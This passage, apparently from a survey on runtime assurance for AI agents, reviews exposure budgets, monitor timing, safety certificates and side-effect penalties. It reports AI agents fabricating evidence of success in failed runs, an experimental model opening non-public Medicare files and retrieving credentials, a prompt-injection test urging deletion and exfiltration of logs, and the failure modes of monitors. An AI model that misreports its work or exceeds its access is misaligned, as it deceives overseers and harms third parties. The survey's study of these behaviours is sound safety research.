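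Caution reduces the amount of work an agent can do. In Mohammadi's simulation, charges at four times the correct level let through only 5% of the proposed spending, while charges at half the correct level caused losses above the tolerance in 32% of runs. Mohammadi prefers to err on the high side, since an operator can see that work has stopped but gets no signal when charges are too low.

Correct charges also block useful purchases. With the budget equal to the tolerance, all the routine purchases before the burst went through, but only 14% of those in the burst did, and afterwards even routine purchases had to wait for the next window. When one workflow overspent, giving each workflow its own budget raised the share of work that a workflow that had not overspent could complete from 48% to 89%. Someone still has to decide which tasks to stop when agents reach a limit, and *Runtime Governance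 for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a limit on rule violations across a fleet, leaves that choice open.

Chen's *Insuring Every Action* measures the downside of caution when language models change databases. Chen recorded 360 runs in which three models proposed changes to a database, then replayed the runs with different budgets.

| Budget | Runs that deleted a table | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
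| up to 5,500 | none | $0 |
| 5,750 | none | $153 |
| 6,250 | none | $227 |
| 6,500 | 53% | $947 |

With a budget of up to 5,500, the monitor blocked every action that carried a price. With a budget of 6,500, the average loss was close to the roughly $1,075 that the models caused without a monitor. Only a narrow range of budgets allows some of the work and still prevents the worst losses.

The jump at the end of the range comes from the reserve required for a single action. In a related live test, deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,360, while the loss from deleting the wrong one was $1,350. A budget of 500 prevented the loss in all 30 runs. A budget of 6,500 covered the reserve, and two of the three models deleted the table every time. An exposure budget limits how much an agent can lose, but it doesn't distinguish a harmful deletion from a useful one that requires the same reserve.

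For some actions there may be no reasonable upper bound. Chen writes that reversing an obligation to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget", and Chen's default is to send such actions to a person when the budget does not cover them. The experiments still assign these actions a numerical value. When Chen replayed recorded airline bookings, raising the budget from 500 to 750 brought reservations within the budget, and the estimated loss rose fourteenfold.

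Delay makes worst-case prices more expensive still, because a charge has to stay on the account until the company knows that nothing went wrong:

*actions per day = budget / (charge per action × days until release)*

Suppose a harmful clean-up job costs 100,000 euros, the company can bear a total loss of 300,000, and it learns that a job was harmless only when the invoices go out correctly 60 days later. It can then run one job every 20 days. If a comparison with the signed contracts cleared each job within a day, the company could run three a day. It could also run three a day without that comparison if it reset the 300,000-euro budget daily, but up to 180 jobs would then be unresolved at any time, with a possible loss of 18 million euros.

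### When there is no threshold

An exposure budget needs a unit of loss and a limit, and gradual harm may have neither. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing that a filter would block. Over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and make the alternatives harder for the user to consider. The paper presents this as a risk and does not claim that it happens in every system.

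They give three reasons why such harm is hard to detect. First, a gradual loss of confidence leaves a less clear record than a dangerous answer does. Second, if a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, the isolation may have led the user to the assistant, or both. Third, measuring the harm requires choosing an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average over all users can hide a group that is doing badly.

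The effects also interact, so they cannot simply be added up. A repeated answer can become more credible, details that a user shares for separate tasks can reveal more in combination, and a later reply can correct an earlier one. It is also uncertain whether a given action harms or helps. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion, so a running total that counted every conversation as harmful would sometimes count a benefit as a harm.

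Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, also discuss harms that build up "without crossing any single detectable threshold", such as users losing real choice as they delegate more decisions. They argue that only a system that continuously traces which components contributed to an outcome, and acts on what it finds, could interrupt such harms. But runtime assurance would also need a line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, because without one there is no safe set, and so no moment at which the system leaves the recoverable set.

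A designer can set an arbitrary threshold, for example by limiting each user to ten hours a week with an assistant. This treats gradual harm as a running total with a known limit, which a simple counter can enforce. But the counter measures hours rather than harm, so it would cut off people whom the assistant helps and miss those who come to depend on it while using it nine hours a week.

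## What measurements and incidents show about timing

In the invented example of the company with overwritten prices, the loss point came 13 days before the first complaint. To find out how often this happens with real agents, researchers have to date the action, the loss point and the first evidence in each record of the agents' work. They have done this for coding agents and, in a different way, for simulated robots. For effects on outside organisations, only a few incidents have published dates.

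### Coding agents that fail early

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work through a command line, typing a command, reading the output and deciding what to type next. The study combined seven language models with three scaffolds, the programs that pass commands and output between a model and a computer. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark that judges a run only by the final state of the computer. Zhao and colleagues narrowed the set to 89 tasks so they could compare all 21 combinations on the same ones. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed.

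They marked three steps in each failed run:

- The *decisive error* is the error that determined the eventual failure. It need not be the agent's first.
- *Lock-in* is the point after which the agent never made a correct recovery.
- The *first observable sign* is the earliest output that showed something had gone wrong.

These correspond roughly to the action, the loss point and the first evidence.

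Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then read the whole run, checked the evidence and decided each label. Their agreement on the three steps was at least 0.94 on weighted kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high for a judgement about when a run became hopeless, but both people worked from the same draft, which may have made their answers more similar.

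| Moment in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First observable sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median repair window, the number of steps between an agent's decisive error and lock-in, is one step, even though the median error occurs at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12. The median window need not equal the five-step difference between those medians. For example, suppose three runs make their decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 20 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 20. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the windows are 10, 1 and 0 steps, with a median of 1.

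The real windows vary just as widely. In 39% of the failed runs, the error left no steps for recovery, so a monitor would have had no time to act. In 44% it left three or more, and 239 runs, about a fifth, stayed recoverable for more than ten.

The median of 16 for the first sign covers only the runs in which one appeared. Zhao and colleagues report that 72% of failed runs received an observable error signal, so including the other 28% would make the typical delay longer. In some runs the sign came before lock-in, and the share in which it came after can't be calculated from the medians.

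In one run, the first sign of an error appeared 17 steps after the agent was locked into it. The agent had to build a website inside an existing project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without printing an error, and the agent took the blank output for success. By step 6 it had committed itself to the wrong folder, and it spent the next 16 steps writing pages there. At step 23 it tried to save its work to the project's version history, and a message showed that it was not in a project.

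This run also shows how much "lock-in" depends on the agent. At step 23, a person could presumably have moved the finished pages to the right folder in a minute. The evidence came late because neither the agent nor a monitor looked for it. Asking the computer for the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the error at once.

### A monitor that read the runs as they happened

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could have caught the failures in time. They gave another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the opening part of a run and had it predict whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

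When the monitor flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time, but it found at most 28.8% of the cases that had passed lock-in. Its median lead time was zero, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in. Such a monitor would be of little use to a system that has to switch to a fallback while the fallback still works.

The lead time is weaker evidence about monitors in general than it seems. The monitor had to detect whether lock-in had already happened, so even a perfect monitor would never have raised a flag before lock-in. A monitor trained to intervene earlier would instead have to recognise errors that the agent can still repair. The low detection rate is harder to attribute to the task, because the monitor missed most failures even after lock-in.

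Part of the reason was missing information. The monitor found 18.2% of the cases when given only the task's name and 28.8% when given its main requirements. Detection rose most, from 3% to 22%, for runs in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, because doing the wrong job looks the same as doing the right one if the monitor isn't given that requirement. Problems in the computing environment, such as a blocked connection, showed in the agent's behaviour, and detection of these rose only from 38% to 42%.

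Zhao and colleagues also classified the causes of the decisive errors. In 58% of failed runs, the information needed to avoid the error was already available, and the agent ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common cause, at 31%, was acting on an assumption that the agent had not checked. Better monitors could catch more of these errors, since a monitor can in principle be given any information the agent has.

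The agent's own account of its progress is unreliable. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success using fabricated evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. A monitor that relied on the agent's reports would therefore get its most misleading information just after the loss point.

A late switch would still have saved some effort, because only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In the others the agent carried on, typically for another 21 steps when it was repairing the wrong problem. In a benchmark those steps waste computing time, but if the agent had access to real records, halting it would also prevent any further damage it could do in them.

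Three limits of the study matter for runtime assurance. The models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and newer ones may check their assumptions more often or fail in ways that are harder to see. The harm was a failed task in an isolated copy of a computer, with no outside consequences such as a sent letter or an expired backup. Most importantly, "unrecoverable" means only that nobody observed a recovery, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. To learn whether a run could still have been saved at a given point, someone would have to go back to that point and try.

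### Going back to the moment of the alarm

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that steer a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted the robot from each saved state several times with small random disturbances, for a total of 128,340 runs. They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the robot's chance of finishing in time was at least 50%.

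The experiment compared two responses to an alarm. The robot either carried on or first ran a fixed recovery script, in which the arm freezes, lets go of anything it is holding and draws back. The table gives the results for 66 failures of one model on the harder of two sets of tasks, each with a limit of 220 steps.

| Response | Failures with a recoverable state | Median last recoverable step |
|---|---|---|
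| Carry on | 14 | 44 |
| Recovery script | 33 | 64 |
| Whichever is better | 34 | 64 |

With the script, an alarm could have prevented more than twice as many failures, although the robot and its mistakes were the same. In the remaining 32 failures, neither response gave the robot an even chance of success from any saved state, so an alarm at the first step would have been too late for both.

The same script made recovery possible in fewer cases when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the model by adding noise to its movements. Of 87 failures, 51 had a recoverable state if the robot carried on, but only 41 did if it ran the script. In a side experiment with the second model, they gave the robot a fresh time allowance after the intervention instead of the time left from the original one. This changed whether the failure was judged recoverable in 29 of 55 cases.

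They also found that recoverability does not always fall steadily. In 8 of 20 failures that they re-examined with 32 continuations per state, the script's chance of success fell and later rose. They found no such case when the robot simply carried on. They do not trace the rises to a cause, but the arm's position could be one. For example, letting go of a block may be useless while the arm is over the edge of a table but work well a second later.

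Gaps in the recoverable set complicate the picture of a single loss point. Switching earlier usually helps a monitor, because the system moves towards the edge of the recoverable set and then over it. But if the set has gaps, an early switch can fall into one, and a monitor that waited would do better. The F-16 system has a similar gap during aerial refuelling, though its designers know about it in advance. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues handle gaps by timing alarms against the *last* recoverable state, whatever happened before it.

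### Late alarms and useless alarms

By this measure, if the robot carried on after the alarm, each robot monitor sounded too late, after the last recoverable state, in more than half of the failures that allowed a comparison. But an alarm at a random moment was also late in about 73% of recoverable failures for the model in the table. For example, if the last useful moment is step 44 of 220, a random alarm has an 80% chance of coming too late.

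The coding study has no such baseline, but one would probably give a similar result. In a run of 27 steps that locks in at step 12, a random alarm would come too late more than half of the time. Late alarms are therefore weak evidence that a monitor is bad. The loss may simply come early, leaving even a much better monitor little time to act.

An alarm that comes in time can still do more harm than good if false alarms are frequent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate when acting on alarms pays off, for the simple response of stopping the robot and starting the task again. They measure all costs in resets and assume that a typical successful attempt takes time worth a tenth of a reset. Their formula amounts to:

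*highest worthwhile false-alarm rate = (failures / successes) × (saving per failure / cost per false alarm)*

One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had not moved for a while. In its test, 13.7% of attempts failed. Stopping them early saved the time of only 0.079 resets per failure on average, because the monitor missed some failures and caught the others late. Each false alarm wasted the time of 1.24 resets, mainly because an attempt that would have succeeded had to be restarted. The monitor would therefore save time overall only if it raised false alarms in less than 0.137/0.863 × 0.079/1.24, or about 1%, of successful attempts. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so switching it off would have saved time. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could raise false alarms in at most 2% to 3.3% of successful attempts before it wasted more time than it saved.

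With the two full-strength models, both tested on the harder set of tasks, none of the four kinds of monitor clearly reduced overall losses compared with never intervening, although most scored well on the usual measures of accuracy and timing. One kind did reduce overall losses with a weakened model that failed in 34% of attempts, because frequent failures give a monitor more chances to prevent losses.

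These figures would change if failures did damage. All 262 failures in the study were timeouts, so missing one did little harm. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and an alarm at the usual moment prevented that damage, the highest worthwhile rate for the same monitor would rise from 1% to about 11%, and acting on its alarms would be worthwhile. For an agent that handles money or records, whether acting on alarms is worthwhile therefore depends on how much damage they can still prevent, which depends on the loss point.

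Alarms also come too late in systems that don't use learning. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, audited industrial control systems and found that, by the time of the alarm, the deployed recovery procedure could no longer handle 72% of the cases one detector caught and 80% of those another caught. The audit was looking for such cases, so these figures are not general rates.

There is also evidence of earlier warnings. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Barak Or, 2026) tested a monitor on an agent that answers questions by searching for text. The monitor compared what the agent expected to find with what it found, and averaged the mismatch over three steps. Or reports that the monitor reliably detected trouble before the task failed. But the experiment had only 120 episodes, and Or deliberately introduced the trouble as a gradual mismatch of the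 kind the monitor measured. An agent that confidently builds a website in the wrong folder might produce no mismatch for 20 steps.

### How long real incidents stayed hidden

The best-documented delay outside the laboratory concerns Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In June 2026, an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics service. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better.

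On 23 November Katy Gallagher, Australia's Minister for Government Services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the dates. The agent acted early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the action |
|---|---|---|
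| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |

The first 54 days may reflect a late alarm rather than a latent effect. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing records of its earlier training and evaluation runs, which it began doing only after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a US technology company, in July. If the records from June were enough to identify the breach in August, the evidence was probably there almost immediately, and the alarm was late because nobody had examined them. A monitor that read the runs as they happened might have caught the breach in June.

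The incident was much closer to latent for the agency. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

A better monitor would not have shortened the next 29 days of the delay, which make up about a third of the time between the action and the email. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and that it had since learned to inform them even with partial information.

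Whether this time mattered for recovery depends on the requirement. If the requirement is that no outsider may read the files, the harm occurred at the moment of the action, and any later alarm came too late to prevent it. If the aim is to stop others from using the same weakness, the agency could still act until someone else found it, and each day of delay added to the risk. OpenAI has said that it found no evidence of access to individual medical records.

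OpenAI's account of other material changed. Its email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An organisation can replace a copied password as a fallback until somebody misuses it, but an agency that trusted the email would have had little reason to do so.

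OpenAI's review may find longer delays. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review goes back to November 2025. An incident from that month that was still undiscovered at the time of the hearing would have been hidden for more than ten months. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents.

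Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, according to Information Age. Anthropic told the inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government sites, but in July OpenAI was not aware of any involving its own agents either.

Published incidents can't show how long such delays usually are. Companies have little reason to announce an error they caught within minutes, so short delays are underreported. Incidents that nobody has found yet are also missing, and those tend to have the longest delays.

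The incidents and the coding runs make it reasonable to expect evidence of harm from AI agents to arrive late. They are a much weaker guide to how often the damage was beyond repair, because nobody went back and tried other fallbacks, as the robot researchers did. They also don't show how many of the late warnings a better monitor would have raised earlier, though the wrong folder and the June records suggest that some of the evidence was available much earlier.

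## Safety certificates over a simplified description of the world

A monitor that waits for signs of trouble will react late when those signs are delayed. A filter that refuses dangerous actions beforehand avoids this problem, but its designer has to know how likely each action is to lead to harm. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) estimates this from logs of earlier runs and calculates an upper limit on the chance that an agent does irreversible harm during a task. The limit holds whichever language model controls the agent, and the method is among the most explicit attempts so far at a formal guarantee for agents that use tools.

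### A few facts instead of the transcript

A language model chooses its next step from the whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses. In their test with a file system, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write files, whether it has received confirmation, and whether it has ever issued a destructive call. They also reduce the agent's actions to a few types: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and halt. Halting hands control to a person and ends the task.

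The filter is a list of the action types permitted in each state, where a state is one combination of facts. The designer marks some states as unsafe and fixes a number of steps. The certificate is then a limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state within those steps. It depends on four assumptions:

1. The facts suffice. Given the current facts and the action, nothing else in the transcript changes the odds of what comes next.
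2. Unsafe states are permanent.
3. Halting is always safe. From any state that is not already unsafe, it leads with certainty to a safe end.
4. Outcomes do not depend on who acts. A file system responds to a deletion in the same way whichever model issued it.

### The worst controller and the worst odds

The calculation works backwards from the last step. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. Before that, it follows a recursion:

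*risk with k steps left = highest average risk with k − 1 steps left, over all permitted actions*

The average weights each state an action can lead to by its probability. Taking the highest value means assuming that the controller always picks the most dangerous permitted action. Baheri and Wei prove that no controller can do worse, even one that remembers everything or chooses at random. A company can therefore replace one model with another without repeating the calculation.

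Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of destroying a file, and every other action is harmless. With one step left, the risk is 1%. With two, it is 1% + 99% × 1% = 1.99%, and with ten, it is 9.6%. If the company accepts a risk of at most 5%, the filter has to forbid edits unless the designer adds facts that count them, which would let the filter permit the first five.

In practice nobody knows the 1%. For each combination of state and action, Baheri and Wei count how often each outcome followed in the logs, then allow for error:

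*allowance = √[(2/n) × ln((2^m − 2) × R/δ)]*

Here *n* is the number of logged outcomes, *m* the number of possible outcomes, *R* the number of combinations whose outcome is uncertain, and δ the accepted chance that any of the allowances is too small. With 4,000 logged edits, two possible outcomes, 100 combinations and a δ of 5%, the allowance is 0.064. It covers the errors for both outcomes together, so the true chance of destroying a file could be 3.2 percentage points higher than the logged rate. An edit that destroyed a file 1% of the time is therefore treated as a 4.2% risk, and a limit of 5% now permits only one such edit.

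The designer has to fix *n* before looking at the logs, because the agent's earlier results influenced which situations it met later. If a combination has too few records, the calculation assumes the worst outcome the designer listed as possible. The filter therefore blocks an untried action that could lead to harm, even if the logs contain no accidents.

The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the calculated risk is at least as high as the true risk for every controller that obeys the filter. A program builds the filter by first permitting everything, then forbidding one action at a time until the calculated risk is low enough. This always succeeds, because a filter that permits only halting has a calculated risk of zero.

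### Zero unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. They set the maximum acceptable risk at 10% and obtained a filter with a calculated risk of 7.2%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%, so the calculation overestimated the risk. The filter forbade about half of all state-action combinations. They then built new filters from 200 independent sets of logs, and the true risk never exceeded the calculated risk.

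The file system was a harder test because the logs came from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact calculated a risk of zero, and an adversarial controller subject to that filter always did harm. The filter with the allowance forbade 4.2% of the combinations and stopped the adversary completely.

They then put seven controllers behind that filter: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each at two settings for randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of these the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. The table shows the scripted agent and the three models at the less random setting.

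| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, with filter | Task done, no filter | Task done, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. With 95% confidence, each controller's true harm rate is below 2% and their average is below 0.29%. The filter even helped the middle model finish more tasks. That model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and when the filter blocked the call, the model went back and got it.

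The harm in the file system was cumulative because it came from pairs of actions, such as a deletion followed by a message. The filter could prevent this because one of its facts recorded the earlier deletion. A designer who knows a dangerous combination beforehand can handle it this way. But every harm in the experiments was itself one of the agent's ten calls in an episode, and none arrived later.

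### Halting while an effect is on its way

Baheri and Wei do not discuss delayed effects, but under their assumptions the certificate can miss them. Suppose an agent posts the thousand letters with the wrong price and then halts. No customer has read one yet, so the state does not count as unsafe, and they assume that halting leads to a safe end. The calculated risk is therefore zero, although the letters will certainly mislead customers on Thursday. More logs would not correct this, because the calculation does not estimate what happens after a halt.

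An agent's work can also continue inside the operator's own systems after the agent is halted. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that the agent may have delegated work, scheduled a task or launched a program that keeps running. Halting can even trigger a program that is set to start when the agent's regular signal stops. Lu proposes recording everything an agent starts, disabling such triggers before the halt, and checking afterwards that nothing is still running. This would make the assumption more realistic for the operator's own systems, but Lu concedes that a shutdown may not be able to undo changes in another organisation's systems. The halt itself may also be incomplete. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks and found cases in which an action took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

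Other fields do not assume that stopping is safe. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how cutting power to a chemical plant can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent, so operators have to follow a set sequence. Perez also imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. The plants stay down after the agent is halted, and their capacity takes days to return. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

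Halting can also break a rule that the agent was about to satisfy. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, and proves that no filter deciding before each action can enforce it without interfering with agents that comply. If the filter lets a payment through, only a later confirmation can satisfy the rule, and an agent halted before confirming never sends one.

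If a designer dropped the assumption and assigned halting a probability of harm, the calculated risk in any state would be at least the risk of halting there, because the filter must always permit halting. Once the wrong letters have been posted, that risk is 1 and no filter can reduce it. To keep the risk low from the start, the filter would have to forbid posting them.

### Harm after the last step

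The certificate covers a fixed number of steps, where each step is an executed call rather than a unit of time. An agent can finish its clean-up and use all its remaining calls in one afternoon, but the wrong invoices go out on day 60, long after the last step the certificate covers. Allowing 1,000 calls instead of ten does not extend the coverage to day 60 if the agent makes them all on day 0.

The certificate also covers only one task at a time. With an accepted risk of 5% per task, a thousand tasks could produce up to 50 harmful outcomes on average, and the certificate would still hold. Harm that adds up across tasks needs to be tracked separately, for example with an exposure budget.

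### Facts that nobody can check

For the overwritten prices, what matters is whether a clean backup exists. Until the complaint, nobody knows which backups are corrupt, so the company can't record this. It can record that a backup exists, but that stays true throughout and so gives no warning.

Ray's theory has the same limit, since its guarantees hold only relative to the facts supplied. A filter can add up transfers exactly, but it has to rely on a fallible judge to decide whether an email contains personal information. *Soteria* (2026), another formal approach, expresses safety rules as logical formulas over tool calls, their inputs and their results. Such a rule can't detect a wrong price if no result shows that it is wrong.

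The certificate deals in probabilities, so nobody has to know whether a particular job was harmful, provided the logs cover each job through to the invoices. If one clean-up job in 200 does damage, the designer can then give each job a 0.5% chance of harm. But if the logs stop at "finished without errors", they record all 200 jobs as successes. If the designer then lists only "finished" and "failed" as possible outcomes, the guarantee no longer holds, because, as Baheri and Wei warn, it requires the list to be complete.

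Even with complete logs, estimating such a low risk takes a lot of data. With the same settings as before, 4,000 jobs leave an allowance of 3.2 percentage points, more than six times the true risk. Reducing the allowance to half a percentage point would take about 166,000 jobs, each followed for up to 60 days.

The 0.5% also describes only the agent that produced the logs. A new model might misread rare price codes ten times as often, yet the filter would treat both models' edits as the same type of action. Outcomes would then depend on which model acts, and the company would have to repeat the calculation each time it swapped models. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by requiring the action type or the facts to record every detail that matters. Here, nobody has checked the relevant detail, which is whether each new price matches the signed contract.

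### How much hidden history the bound can absorb

Baheri and Wei do not require the facts to be perfect. Two transcripts may agree on every fact and still give different odds for the next state. To measure the deviation, add up the differences in probability over all possible next states. If the sum never exceeds η, the certificate can be repaired by raising the calculated risk:

*largest addition = number of steps × η/2*

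With two possible outcomes, a deviation of 0.02 means that hidden history changes the chance of harm by one percentage point. Over 30 steps, this adds up to 30 × 0.02/2 = 0.3 to the calculated risk. To keep the addition under 0.05, the deviation has to stay below about 0.003, which corresponds to a change of about a sixth of a percentage point in the chance of harm.

The allowance is useless for a fully latent effect. The invoices are certain to be wrong after a harmful clean-up and right after a harmless one. If the tracked facts are the same in both cases, the deviation is 2, the largest possible value, and a single step can add 1 to the calculated risk.

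Tests on logs can detect missing facts, but not at the precision this requires. Baheri and Wei tested whether the outcome of an action also depended on the state one step earlier. In the file system, the largest deviation they measured was 0.08. Randomly shuffling the same data often produced values almost as high as 0.20, so the test found no evidence of hidden history, but it could not have confirmed a limit of 0.003. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test did detect that a fact was missing.

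A test that looks one step back can miss a delayed effect that depends on a call made 30 steps earlier. Looking further back quickly leaves too few records to test. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account on the grid, the number of combinations with enough records fell from 160 to zero. They acknowledge that the test can refute a choice of facts but never certify one.

History did matter in another set of agent runs. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reduced 357 runs to five levels of risk and tried to predict the next level. Its predictions were right 75.3% of the time from the current level alone, 81.6% with the previous level added, and 83.6% with the previous two. This is not a strict test of the assumption, because the model leaves out the agent's choice of action, which the earlier levels may partly reveal. The extra history also did not change how many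 violations the monitor caught.

### What a designer can change

These are failures of particular models, and a designer who expects delayed effects can build a better one, for example by adding facts that somebody can check. The model could record whether a bulk edit has run since anyone last compared the prices with the contracts, which can be checked, unlike whether a clean backup exists. It would then treat every unchecked bulk edit as possibly harmful. But someone must have realised beforehand that bulk edits can be wrong in a way that only the contracts reveal. The filter also can't make anyone do the comparison, because the agent may always halt instead, so the company needs a separate process that does it by day 28.

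Adding facts to the description also requires more data, since each one can double the number of states. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) explains that a filter that uses only the current state is not powerful enough when its inputs arrive late. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), adding the missing history turns the problem into an ordinary one with exponentially many states. With six types of action, there are 6^5 = 7,776 possible histories of the last five actions.

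Another option is to lengthen the horizon and let time pass in steps, for example one a day, which requires adding a clock to the state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for traffic rules with deadlines by adding a countdown with a separate state for each remaining step. A 60-day countdown would multiply the number of states by 61. The clock needs no data because it is certain to advance. But if the same logs have to cover 61 times as many uncertain combinations, the allowance in the earlier example grows more than ninefold, from 0.064 to about 0.62. The limit on hidden history also tightens, to a deviation of about 0.0017 over 60 steps. The designer also has to know the latest day on which the harm could occur, and for a customer's reaction there may be no such day.

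The designer can also call the commitment itself unsafe. If posting a letter with the wrong price is the harm, it counts under the certificate on Monday, even though the agent then halts and the letter doesn't arrive until Thursday. This works well if the filter can compare the letter with a correct price list; otherwise it has to forbid all letters. *POLAR* takes a similar approach and vetoes calls that no permitted later action could reverse. Four of the six airline-booking agents tested in such settings scored better on average with the veto. But *POLAR* relies on handwritten rules about what is reversible, and the paper acknowledges that they are not guaranteed to be correct.

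Calling every price overwrite unsafe would stop the useful jobs as well as the harmful ones. It would also treat the harm as permanent from day 0, although the company can still restore the prices until day 28. A milder rule counts each job as a 0.5% chance of reaching an unsafe state. Ten jobs in one task would then carry a 4.9% risk, just within a limit of 5%. With the allowance for 4,000 logged jobs, each job counts as a 3.7% chance, so the filter can permit only one per task.

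## Forecasting what an action will do later

The certificate assigns every bulk edit the same chance of harm because it is based on the outcomes of past bulk edits. Forecasting the consequences of each particular edit might separate the dangerous ones from the useful ones. Researchers studying side effects developed the basic method for small simulated worlds. In 2026, several groups built monitors that use language models to forecast harm by AI agents.

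### Simulating an agent that stops

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues studied agents that learn from rewards. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase, and a designer can't list everything the agent should leave alone. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that depends on how far the world has moved from a *baseline*, the state the designer compares it with.

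If the baseline is the state at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that are none of its business. In one of their examples, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. Eating is irreversible, so the agent avoids a penalty by taking the dish away. Comparing with a world in which the agent does nothing removes this incentive, because the customer eats the sushi there too. "Does nothing" can mean two things:

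- With the *initial baseline*, the agent has never acted at all.
- With the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the agent has taken all its earlier actions but does nothing in place of the latest one.

*Relative reachability* measures distance from the baseline by the options the agent has lost. In the simplest version, a state's reachability is 1 if the agent could still bring it about and 0 if it could not. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. For example, three vases, each intact or broken, have eight possible states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 7/8.

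Comparing the two states directly misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt that will carry it off the edge. The vase is still intact just after the action. When it later breaks, it also breaks in the stepwise baseline, because doing nothing at that point would not save it.

An *inaction rollout* solves this by running a model of the world forward on the assumption that the agent does nothing more. The method runs one rollout from the state after the action and another from the baseline, and gives each a value for every state that the agent might want to reach:

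*rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)*

Here *V* with a number is the reachability of that state after so many steps of the rollout, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The penalty for the action is then:

*average over all states of max(rollout value without the action − rollout value with it, 0)*

Suppose the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, and γ is 0.9. Without the action, an intact vase stays within reach forever, so the value is 1. With the action, an intact vase is within reach only at steps 0 and 1, so the value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The loss is 0.81, or γ².

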